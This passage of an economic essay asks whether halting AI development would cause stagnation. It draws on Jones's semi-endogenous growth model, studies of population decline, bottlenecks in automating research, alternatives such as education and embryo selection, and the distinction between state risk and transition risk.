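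The starting growth rate matters more. American output per worker has grown by 2% a year. Starting from that rate, and including the extra capital that better technology attracts, income could rise to at most about 2.2 times today's level if β is 3, or 7.4 times if β is 0, with the population shrinking by 1% a year. A slower population decline also raises the ceiling. In Jones's own example, where the population falls by 0.5% a year, the semi-endogenous model gives a ceiling of 1.9 to 2.5 times today's income.

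### How long it takes to reach the ceiling

Jones reports that productivity takes 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling in the semi-endogenous model, and around 250 years in the fully endogenous one. He gives these figures for the example with a 1% population decline, but they fit a decline of 0.5%. At 1%, the formulas in his appendix give 49 to 73 years for the semi-endogenous model and about 97 years for the fully endogenous one. A faster population decline ends growth sooner and lowers the ceiling.

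The next table applies the same formulas to a constant population and to one that falls by 1% a year. Income per person starts at 1 and grows by 1% in the first year.

| Years from now | β = 0, constant population | β = 0, falling population | β = 3, constant population | β = 3, falling population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 148 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
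| Ceiling | none | 2.7 | none | 1.6 |

If β is about 3, a shrinking population makes little difference in the first century. People become 1.4 times as rich as today, compared with 1.6 times without the decline and 2.7 times with steady growth of 1%. Most of the loss relative to steady growth comes from ideas getting harder to find. The table also counts years from the start of the population decline, which may be another thirty to sixty years away. The demographic argument therefore adds little to the argument about research productivity for a halt to AI that lasts fifty or a hundred years. It matters much more for a halt that lasts several centuries, because it turns very slow growth into a plateau.

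### What stops, and what does not

Living standards in the model stop rising but do not fall. The last generations on Jones's empty planet are very small, but richer than anyone alive today. Once income per person has levelled off, total output shrinks with the population.

This assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would eventually get poorer. He mentions Tasmania, where the economist Michael Kremer found that technology declined over thousands of years, and nearby Flinders Island, where the small population died out. Kremer thought such losses had limited importance for the world as a whole. Written records make them less likely now, but a manual is not much use without people who have practised what it describes. A world of 100 million people might struggle to maintain every specialised skill that a modern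 chip factory needs, and Jones's model leaves that problem out.

A small population could also sustain growth if it were stable. If the world settled at one billion people, they would keep making discoveries, and living standards would have no ceiling. A return to replacement fertility would therefore remove the ceiling even if it came very late, as long as enough people were left to continue research.

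People in a shrinking population would each inherit more machines and buildings, but this would not make them richer forever. Jones points out that capital wears out by 3% to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%. People then have to keep replacing their machines, and capital per person settles at a steady level. Some models do produce endless growth from inherited capital, but they assume that it never wears out. Land doesn't wear out, and more of it per person would help somewhat, but one person can do only so much with it. Jones asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with a whole planet of land and minerals would really have an enormous income.

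Jones says that his result is not a forecast. Medicine might bring death rates close to zero, for example, so the population could grow even with few births. He also allows that AI might do enough of the research for growth to continue without more people.

### Baby busts and growth booms

The main empirical evidence against the view that a shrinking population would end growth comes from *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines what happened to economies after seventy years of falling birth rates. It found that lower birth rates went with faster growth in output per working-age adult, and that total output did not suffer.

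It is hard to measure how population affects growth because prosperity also affects birth rates, attracts migrants and lengthens lives. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compare birth rates in 1950 with growth from 1970 to 2020, since a baby born in 1950 reaches working age in 1970. They also control for each country's income and its numbers of younger and older workers in 1970. The comparison works if nothing else that affected growth after 1970 was connected with birth rates in 1950.

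Across 107 countries, one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% higher output per working-age adult in 2020. That is a large difference in birth rates, about half the fall in the world average between 1950 and 2025, from 3.78 to 1.71 births per 100 people. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 1% to 56%.

They made a similar comparison between 722 local labour markets in the United States, where they could adjust wages for workers' age, sex, race and education. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with wages about 16% higher in 2020. The smaller effect is to be expected because differences in birth rates fade faster between American regions than between countries, and so change the workforce less.

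The timing supports the interpretation, because in both sets of data incomes show no clear response until the smaller generation reaches working age, and the gap then widens over the following decades. The paper also cites a study of China's one-child policy, which applied only to the Han majority. Provinces with a larger share of Han Chinese had faster economic growth between 1978 and 1998, though the study compared only 28 provinces.

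The country results are fragile, however. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for schooling, urbanisation and region together, the estimate over fifty years dropped from 0.23 to 0.04 (in logarithms), with a standard error of 0.12. It also lost statistical significance when they compared each country only with itself over time. The American results held up in both tests. High birth rates in 1950 may partly reflect customs or weak institutions that also held growth back later, which would be a bigger problem for comparisons between countries than for comparisons within one.

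### How scarce workers could raise productivity

Acemoglu and colleagues think the cause is labour-saving technology. When young workers are scarce, they are expensive, and firms have more reason to buy or develop machines that do their work. In the paper's model, a company that sells such machines normally invests too little in improving them because it captures only part of the benefit. A shortage of workers pushes investment closer to the best level. If the response is strong enough, total output can rise even though fewer people are working.

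Fifty years after a one-point drop in the birth rate, the working-age population is about 16% smaller. Workers receive roughly 60% of national income, so the smaller workforce alone would lower output by almost 10%. To keep total output the same, better technology and extra capital would have to make up that loss, a large but not absurd requirement. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity was about 16% higher after the same fifty years, which is more than enough.

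Other data support the same conclusion. Countries with lower birth rates moved towards high-tech exports and had a larger share of their patents in computing and in labour-intensive industries. The evidence on automation patents is weaker and reaches statistical significance only in the first decade. Acemoglu and colleagues also tested more familiar explanations. They found that lower birth rates did not bring more women into work, and that better schooling explained only a small part of the rise in American wages.

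Acemoglu and colleagues use deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer people from the effect of having fewer young people. Soldiers were mostly young men, while civilian deaths were spread more evenly across ages. Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the population were associated with income per person about 10% higher in 1985. Civilian deaths of the same size were associated with income about 4% lower, although that estimate could easily be due to chance. They conclude that a shortage of young workers raises productivity, but a smaller population by itself does not.

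The comparison covers only thirty-one countries, which is very few for this purpose, and it adjusts only for income in 1935. Poland lost an enormous number of civilians, but the four decades of communism that followed could explain a low income in 1985 on their own. West Germany and Japan lost many soldiers and then had some of the fastest growth in history, for reasons economists still dispute.

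However, Hellwagner and Weber (2024), in *Labor Market Adjustments to Population Decline*, used data from 1875 to 2019 and found that population decline tends to lower total factor productivity, though more people take jobs and each worker has more capital, which partly offsets the loss. They found no significant change in wages, which is a problem for a theory in which scarce workers become expensive. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion objects that a shrinking population also means fewer customers, so firms have less reason to buy robots to make goods. It cites earlier work co-authored by Acemoglu showing that larger markets lead to more new drugs.

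### Whether this answers Jones

Acemoglu and colleagues say their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. This is true of models in which each country's growth depends on its own population, but their comparisons cannot test Jones's argument, which is about the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas.

A country can do well with fewer people when other countries keep supplying it with ideas. If Japan shrinks while the rest of the world grows, Japanese firms can still use German machine tools, American software and Korean chips. If they respond to a shortage of workers by adopting these faster than other countries do, Japan may well grow faster per worker. But that would not show that the whole world could shrink and do well, because the world has no outside source of ideas.

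For the same reason, the statistics cannot provide a test. The study compares countries over the same years and removes the growth they have in common, which would include any gain from a larger world population making technology improve faster everywhere. The world's population roughly tripled between 1950 and 2020, so the data contain no period in which the number of people who might have new ideas was falling. Commuting zones are even less useful here because they all share one national economy.

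The age effect also has a limit. As birth rates fall, younger workers become scarcer relative to older ones. But once a population has been shrinking at a constant rate for about a lifetime, its mix of ages stabilizes and the relative shortage stops getting worse. The shortage might leave productivity permanently higher than it would otherwise have been, because firms use more machines. For productivity to keep growing forever, someone would have to keep inventing better machines.

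Still, the study weakens one common worry about population, that an ageing workforce is enough to stop growth. If it were, growth should have slowed by now in countries that have aged quickly, and these results show little sign of that. This makes a sharp slowdown in the next few decades less likely. The paper is cautious about extending the result further, because China and several other countries are about to age and shrink much faster than anything in the data.

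Labour-saving technology would be a much more direct answer to Jones's argument if it could do the work of researchers as well as factory workers, because the N in his model would then no longer be a count of people.

### Education in place of people

Better education could also make up for a smaller population. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, argues in reply to Jones that innovation depends on skills as well as population size. *Endogenous depopulation and economic growth* (2025), a working paper from Vienna, presents a growth model in which parents choose between having more children and educating each child better. In that model, growth can continue "under certain conditions" while the population falls. *Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline* (2024), by the Göttingen economist Strulik, also argues that growth can continue.

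If research effort depends on the number of people multiplied by their average skill, skill has to rise at least as fast as the population falls to keep research effort constant. For productivity to grow at a steady rate when β is above zero, skill has to rise faster than the population falls, forever. If skill grew by 1.5% a year and the population fell by 1%, effective research effort would rise by 0.5% a year. With β = 3 and λ = 1, this would eventually raise productivity by about 0.17% a year, in addition to whatever more skilled workers added to output directly.

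Jones considers this possibility in a footnote and finds it implausible. He supposes that people build up skill by studying, and that the skill they already have helps them learn more. If that help has diminishing returns, skill eventually levels off and the ceiling on living standards comes back. If the returns increase, skill explodes. Skill grows steadily only if the returns are exactly constant.

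For that case to apply to people, each generation would have to get a constant percentage more out of the same sixteen years of schooling than the one before, indefinitely. Every child starts by knowing nothing, and Jones says that data on individual workers have not shown returns to education rising in this way. If the population fell by 1% a year for 500 years, each person would have to contribute about 150 times as much to research as people do now to make up for the smaller population.

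That is a good argument against education as a permanent solution, but a much weaker one against using it to buy time. Few workers do research today, and raising that share tenfold, through better schooling and more jobs in science, could offset 230 years of population decline at 1% a year. The real figure is probably lower, because the new researchers might be less gifted on average than current ones. With that increase, a plateau caused by too few people would be several centuries away, though growth would still slow in the meantime if ideas keep getting harder to find.

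## Whether advanced AI is the main way out

Better education can make up for a shrinking population only for a few centuries. Software might do so indefinitely, which is why many people who worry about stagnation place their hopes in AI. They claim that advanced AI could restart growth, that nothing else could, and that existing AI is not enough. The case against a long halt depends on all three claims. If current models or some other remedy could keep growth going, a halt would slow progress but not end it.

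### AI in the idea production function

Suppose AI systems could do everything a researcher does, and let M be the number of human researchers it would take to do their work. The idea production function then becomes

growth rate of A = α × (N + M)^λ × A^(−β)

A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train, but an AI researcher is a copy of a program, so M depends on how much computing power goes into research and how much research each unit of computing power can do. If computing power grows by 8% a year and AI systems use it 4% more efficiently each year, M grows by about 12% a year. Once M is much larger than N, births hardly affect productivity growth. With β = 3 and λ = 1, that growth settles at 4% a year, even if the human population is shrinking.

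But someone has to pay for the computing power. Once firms have added equipment to match, a 1% rise in productivity raises output by about 1.5%, so a society that spends a constant share of its income on computing can afford 1.5% more computing. If β is 3, it needs 3% more research to keep growing at the same rate. Cheaper chips or more efficient AI must make up the difference, or machines must take over ordinary production as well as research. If β is only 1, the extra output more than pays for the extra research, and growth speeds up.

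So far chips have improved much faster than this requires, but they cannot do so forever. Automating production is the more lasting solution. If machines can build more machines without human workers, output no longer depends on population, and each round of growth makes a larger one possible. In some models, income then becomes infinite within a few decades. That is impossible in a real economy, where growth would accelerate only until it hit a limit the models leave out, such as a shortage of energy.

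### The bottleneck objection

All of this assumes that AI can do every task in research. Jones, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers became vastly better at arithmetic, but people still had to do everything else.

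If a research project needs fifty hours of analysis and then fifty hours in the laboratory, an AI that does the analysis instantly cuts the total from a hundred hours to fifty. A faster AI cannot shorten it further. Economists call the remaining tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed.

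Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what this means for a whole economy. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same answer as the laboratory example. Lower values make the bottleneck tighter. At σ = 1 it disappears, and perfecting a single task would make output infinite.

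| Work that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, infinitely good AI in every office job would make the economy only about a fifth larger. But the result depends heavily on σ, and economists have not agreed on its value. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

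These figures are also based on a fixed list of automated tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, new ideas improve machines, firms automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines improve as they have in American private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, roughly twice the recent US rate, so its dates are probably too early.

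Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in one number, Φ. A 1% rise in total output, and so in research spending, eventually produces enough ideas to raise output per person by Φ%. If Φ is above 1, growth feeds on itself and accelerates even with a constant population. If Φ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and in the central case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, long-run growth is

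Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. The computer-industry version has a Φ of about 2. The slower version has a Φ of 0.95, and because Jones and Tonetti assume that the population grows by 1% a year, growth very gradually climbs towards 19%.

That assumption matters a lot because the UN expects the world's population to peak this century. When Φ is 0.95, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero with a constant population, and steady growth is impossible with a shrinking one. In the slower version, growth therefore still depends on births even with AI, because people still do some of the work. However, 0.95 is only slightly below the threshold of 1, and Φ would exceed it if β were 2.8 instead of 3.

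If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Stagnation would arrive even with advanced AI, though at a much higher standard of living. Their examples of work that might stay human for decades include running a kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia through the night and playing professional sports. None of these is a step in research. Such work could hold down measured output while technology kept advancing towards maturity in Bostrom's sense, so the stagnation argument depends mostly on whether research itself has tasks that AI can never do.

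Many research tasks are physical, such as running experiments, building prototypes and testing drugs on patients who take years to recover or relapse. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, these tasks slow innovation so much that AI's help with research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. This holds even in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. They say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it ends in 2030, before ideas have had time to accumulate.

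In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. The optimists mainly dispute how long these links will last. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider slow automation one of the better reasons to doubt explosive growth, but think it is unlikely to prevent such growth. They argue that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so anyone who believes full automation is possible will struggle to describe a future without explosive growth. Automation would be slow only if AI that can do everything needed far more computing power and data than AI that only starts to speed up growth.

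A model by Davidson and colleagues also allows an explosion despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to the research survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

The optimists have the stronger argument about the long run, but the economists have the stronger one about the next decade or two. Bottlenecks delay the large gains but do not prevent them unless machines can never do some research task, and it is hard to name one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, because someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link. If so, the early years of a halt would forgo relatively little growth and avoid a good deal of danger.

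### The evidence at the end of 2026

AI can now do original research of the highest quality in at least one field, mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found it in 88 hours. A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to work that many hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

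These proofs show that computing power can already stand in for N in some research. But mathematics has almost none of the bottlenecks that worry economists, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. A cancer drug, by contrast, has to be tested in patients before anyone knows whether it works. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about the cognitive part of science but weak evidence about the rest.

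AI research is a more typical mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents have sped up the company's own work. Agents completed 23% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours without human help in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

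The share of tasks that agents finish varies widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The tasks they can't finish are weak links that limit how much they speed up research. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at the old speed, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI says that humans are "still central" to AI development, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. The share of tasks the agents finish has grown much more slowly, taking about seven months to double.

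Still, the weak links at OpenAI are getting stronger quickly. The completion rate on half-day tasks doubled in seven months, and the figures don't suggest that progress has stopped on any type of task. But they cover only one company, and work done almost entirely on computers.

None of this has yet had much effect on the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP. Yet by the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect is about 0.6%.

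Furman estimated the effect of demand from building data centres, not how useful AI is. His result would be the same if nobody ever switched the computers on. He left out any productivity gain from using AI, which he thinks has begun but calls "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If so, halting AI would not undo that pickup.

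AI's small effect so far is weak evidence of how large it will become. Carollo and colleagues also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the most impressive research results are only a few months old. Korinek and colleagues observe that muted effects to date are consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the very beginning of an extreme one.

### Alternatives to AI

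With β = 3, research effort has to grow by about 4% a year to keep output per worker growing at 2%. Any one-off increase in research effort therefore sustains normal growth for a certain number of years, which gives a rough way to compare the alternatives.

Many people who could become good researchers never do. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patents to tax records and found that children from rich families were far more likely to become inventors than other children, including those with equally good maths scores. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors. A fourfold increase would allow the number of inventors to grow by 4% a year for about 35 years. The potential is probably larger in countries such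 as India, where far fewer people get the chance to do research. But the newcomers might be less productive on average than the inventors in the data, and finding and training them would take decades.

Better institutions could make existing researchers more productive. In surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and funding agencies, scientists with federal grants said they spent more than 40% of their research time on administration. If they spent all of that time on research instead, research effort would rise by about 80%, which would add another 15 years. The real gain would be smaller, because some administration is useful. But reform might also reduce duplicated work or help firms adopt each other's ideas. This could matter a lot, because there is evidence that growth has become harder to achieve for reasons other than a shortage of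 ideas.

Together, these two changes could sustain normal growth for about fifty years. That would cover most halts anyone is likely to plan, although growth would start to fade once the changes were complete.

Higher fertility can keep adding researchers. If the population kept growing by 1% a year, living standards would eventually grow by 0.5% a year. That population growth would take about 2.8 births per woman, well above the present world average. Maintaining 2% growth in living standards through births alone would take about seven. Even 1% population growth would multiply the population by about 150 in 500 years, which the Earth could hardly support. A return to replacement fertility is more realistic and would remove the Empty Planet ceiling, but growth would still slowly fade, and the extra children wouldn't add to research until they had grown up.

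The most radical alternative is to make humans more intelligent, including by genetic means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for a worldwide ban on building superhuman AI, propose this instead. Couples using in vitro fertilisation can already do a weak version of it by testing several embryos and implanting the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by 11.5 points on average if scientists could read all the relevant genetic differences, which they cannot. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) put the gain at about 2.5 points with the predictors of the time, which have improved since.

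A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more. If everyone's IQ rose by 11.5 points, about one in 80 would reach that level, more than nine times as many. A rise of 2.5 points would increase the number by about 70%. If such people do a large share of important research, a ninefold increase is worth more than fifty years of normal growth.

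Jones's objection to education also doesn't apply to genetic enhancement, because children inherit genes but not schooling, so the gains could accumulate across generations. A ninefold increase every thirty years would be about 7.5% a year, more than growth requires, until the useful genetic differences ran out. This assumes near-perfect prediction and universal use, both very far from today's situation. IQ is also only a rough proxy for the ability to make discoveries, and many people object strongly to selecting or editing children for intelligence. But a halt would have to last a century or more to cause serious stagnation, which leaves time for three or four enhanced generations.

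The claim that only AI could restart growth is therefore too strong. AI would work much faster than the alternatives, and it is the only remedy that could realistically raise growth far above 2% within the lifetimes of people now alive, but avoiding stagnation doesn't require growth that fast. Reform and wider opportunity could postpone stagnation for decades, and genetic enhancement might prevent it, though nobody has shown that it would. A government that halted AI and also neglected or banned these alternatives would face a much greater risk of stagnation than one that pursued them.

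### Growth if AI stops improving

During a halt, firms could keep adopting today's models, and developers could run more copies and write better tools for them, unless the halt also limited computing power.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has estimated productivity growth in a world close to this one. It had Claude examine 100,000 user conversations and judge how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude cut the time by roughly 80%. Anthropic then weighted the savings by each task's share of American wages and assumed that the whole economy would adopt these models over ten years without the models improving. On these assumptions, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and total factor productivity by about 1.1 points.

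The method has obvious weaknesses. Claude graded its own usefulness, and the estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting its work. Anthropic (2026) later measured how often Claude succeeds, and The Decoder reports that this reduced the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Allowing for tasks that AI cannot speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Independent estimates vary even more. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade, and Aghion and Bunel, who expect 0.7.

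At Anthropic's original figure, output per worker after ten years would be about 20% higher than without AI, the equivalent of nine years of normal growth. At the lowest revised figures, it would be 6% to 8% higher, or three to four years' worth. These figures are for the models of late 2025. Today's models are much more capable, so the gain after a halt now would be larger, but it would stop adding to growth once everyone had adopted them.

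Existing AI could also speed up research and so raise growth indirectly. Suppose it doubles research effort, which would happen if it did half of all research work instantly and σ = 0.5. Extra copies would then add very little, because the half still done by people would limit the pace of research. The next table shows the effect of a one-off increase in research effort with β = 3 and a constant human population, starting from today's living standards.

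| Research effort | Living standards after 50 years | After 100 years | Yearly growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 0.4% |
| Doubles once | 2.2 times | 3.0 times | 0.4% |
| Rises tenfold once | 4.6 times | 6.4 times | 0.5% |
| Grows by 4% a year | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 2% |

A tenfold increase in research would make people almost as rich after a century as steady growth of 2% would. But growth by then would be nearly as slow as without AI, because researchers would have used up the easier ideas sooner. If the population also fell by 1% a year, and AI kept multiplying each person's research by the same amount, living standards would again reach a ceiling, at 3.0 or 6.4 times today's level instead of 2.2 times without AI.

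So existing AI probably isn't enough to prevent stagnation, but it could make life on the plateau considerably more comfortable. It would be enough only if today's models, with better tools and robots built around them, could eventually do every research task. The completion rates at OpenAI suggest they are still a long way from that, though people have had little time to learn how to use them well.

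A halt would stop the steady transfer of further tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for any task that people still did at the time. They found that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for tasks that were already automated would have helped less and less, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall growth.

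The estimate is shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated and when, and they present the numbers as preliminary. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the minimum loss falls to 57%. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people, and most of the result no longer holds. An AI halt would also be much less drastic than their hypothetical freeze, since firms could still automate anything that current AI and ordinary machines can handle.

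In the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. A halt until then would cost more than 13%, because steady 2% growth already depends on machines taking over new tasks, and a halt would prevent some of that too. How much more depends on how much automation current models still make possible. In the faster version, a halt until 2060 would cost most of the income people could otherwise have had. After 2060, the main loss in either version is the chance for machines to take over the last research tasks that need people. Unless they do, growth continues to depend on how many people there are and how capable they become.

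## Whether a stagnant civilization is in greater danger

During a long halt to AI, people would miss out on new wealth and knowledge, and they might also lose what they already have. A stagnant civilization would spend centuries with nuclear weapons and the means to engineer new diseases, while inventing few new defences against either. It could therefore collapse or go extinct even if its people lived comfortably.

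### State risk and transition risk

A patient with a weak artery could die in any year it goes untreated, and could also die during the operation to repair it. The yearly danger is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. The operation is a transition risk, which the patient faces once, while moving from one condition to another. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). Nuclear arsenals are a state risk for humanity, while building AI far more capable than people would be mainly a transition risk.

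If the chance of a catastrophe is h every year, the chance of getting through T years without one is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 0.1%, this comes to about 5% over 50 years, 18% over 200 years and 63% over 1,000 years.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI. In this model, running an existing AI system creates a "state hazard" for as long as it is in use, and building a stronger one creates a "step hazard". A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. Slower development doesn't reduce the step hazard, because developers still pass through every level of capability. So a temporary halt adds years of state hazard, and the world then faces the same transition unless people use the time to make it safer.

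Those extra years count against a halt only if AI would have made them safer. If h is 0.1% with or without advanced AI, the halt adds no state risk. If AI would have halved h from the start, a 200-year halt raises the chance of catastrophe from about 9.5% to 18%. AI could also raise h, for example by helping people design pathogens.

### MacAskill's unsustainable plateau

MacAskill argues that humanity cannot safely stop at its present level of technology, because it faces the risk of engineered pandemics and nuclear war and needs further progress to put those dangers behind it. He gives the example of a world that stopped inventing in the 1920s, which would have kept burning fossil fuels until they ran out, and then society would have collapsed.

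The example shows that a level of technology can be comfortable for decades and still be unsustainable. But the argument applies better to the 1920s than to today, because a world frozen in 2026 could still replace its coal plants with solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors, which engineers already know how to build. People could also keep improving these technologies during a halt to AI.

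Other resources do not seem close to running out. If farmland or metals were holding the economy back, their owners could charge a lot for them. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, reports that owners of natural resources have received only 2.5% to 7.5% of the world's income over the past fifty years, and less than 1% in the United States today. These shares are better evidence about scarcity now than in 300 years, but they make resource exhaustion the weakest of the three dangers.

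Kuruc finds that a shrinking population would do very little to ease the pressure on the environment, because births change the size of the population too slowly to matter much for the climate. He and his colleagues simulated what would happen if every country with below-replacement fertility returned to replacement at once. The world's population would be 17% larger in 2100 than otherwise, but the planet would be less than 0.1 °C warmer in 2200, even though the simulation assumed high emissions throughout this century.

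Having more land and minerals per person would not help much either. Kuruc estimates that a 1% smaller population would raise income per person by about 0.05%. Some protection would also cost each person more if the population were smaller. A sea wall costs the same whether 100 million people pay for it or a billion, and so does removing a given amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Kuruc admits that the indirect effects are speculative and could go either way. For example, a fishing limit is easier to accept when fewer people share the catch.

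*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, like *What We Owe the Future*, warns that stagnation can be dangerous. The essay criticises the assumption that if technology stays as it is, society will too. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but countries burned more coal as demand for electricity kept growing. Likewise, the essay argues, stopping AI now would not prevent people from using existing systems to spread disinformation or automate jobs, and society would forgo the productivity gains that could pay for a basic income. The essay concedes that stasis is not necessarily more dangerous than progress, because both carry risks. Its argument is a good reason not to assume that a halt would be safe, but it does not establish how dangerous one would be.

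### Why faster growth might be safer

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner have made the most detailed argument that stagnation is dangerous. In the latest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Growth can lower risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

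An earlier version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), sets out the mathematics. In the simplest case, the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, so the risk at each level is roughly the yearly danger multiplied by the number of years humanity stays there. If the danger is 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18% over 200 years and 9.5% over 100. Faster growth lowers the total risk even if the next level is more dangerous, because it shortens the time spent there too.

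If technology stops advancing for good, the danger continues forever and catastrophe becomes certain. Going back to a safer past would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might fall, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dangerous biotechnology again. If the world were reset enough times, disaster would presumably follow.

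This leaves open why the danger should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can trade income for safety:

yearly danger = c × A^a × x^b

Here A is the highest income per person that technology allows, x is the fraction of it that people consume, and c is a constant. People give up the rest of that income for safety, either by spending it directly or by forgoing profitable but dangerous activities. The exponent a is above zero, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody does anything about it. The exponent b is larger than a, so people could lower the danger by holding their consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

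People would want to spend more on safety as they got richer, because extra consumption would matter less to them. Economists use a number called γ to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls. The benefit of 1% more consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is current consumption. If γ is 1.5, people who consume four times as much gain half as much from a 1% increase. Staying alive is worth at least as much to them as before, so they would give up a larger share of their income for the same improvement in safety.

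There is some evidence for this pattern. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth in research on alternative energy. But health care is an imperfect comparison, because people buy it mainly for themselves, while protection against extinction benefits everyone whether they pay or not.

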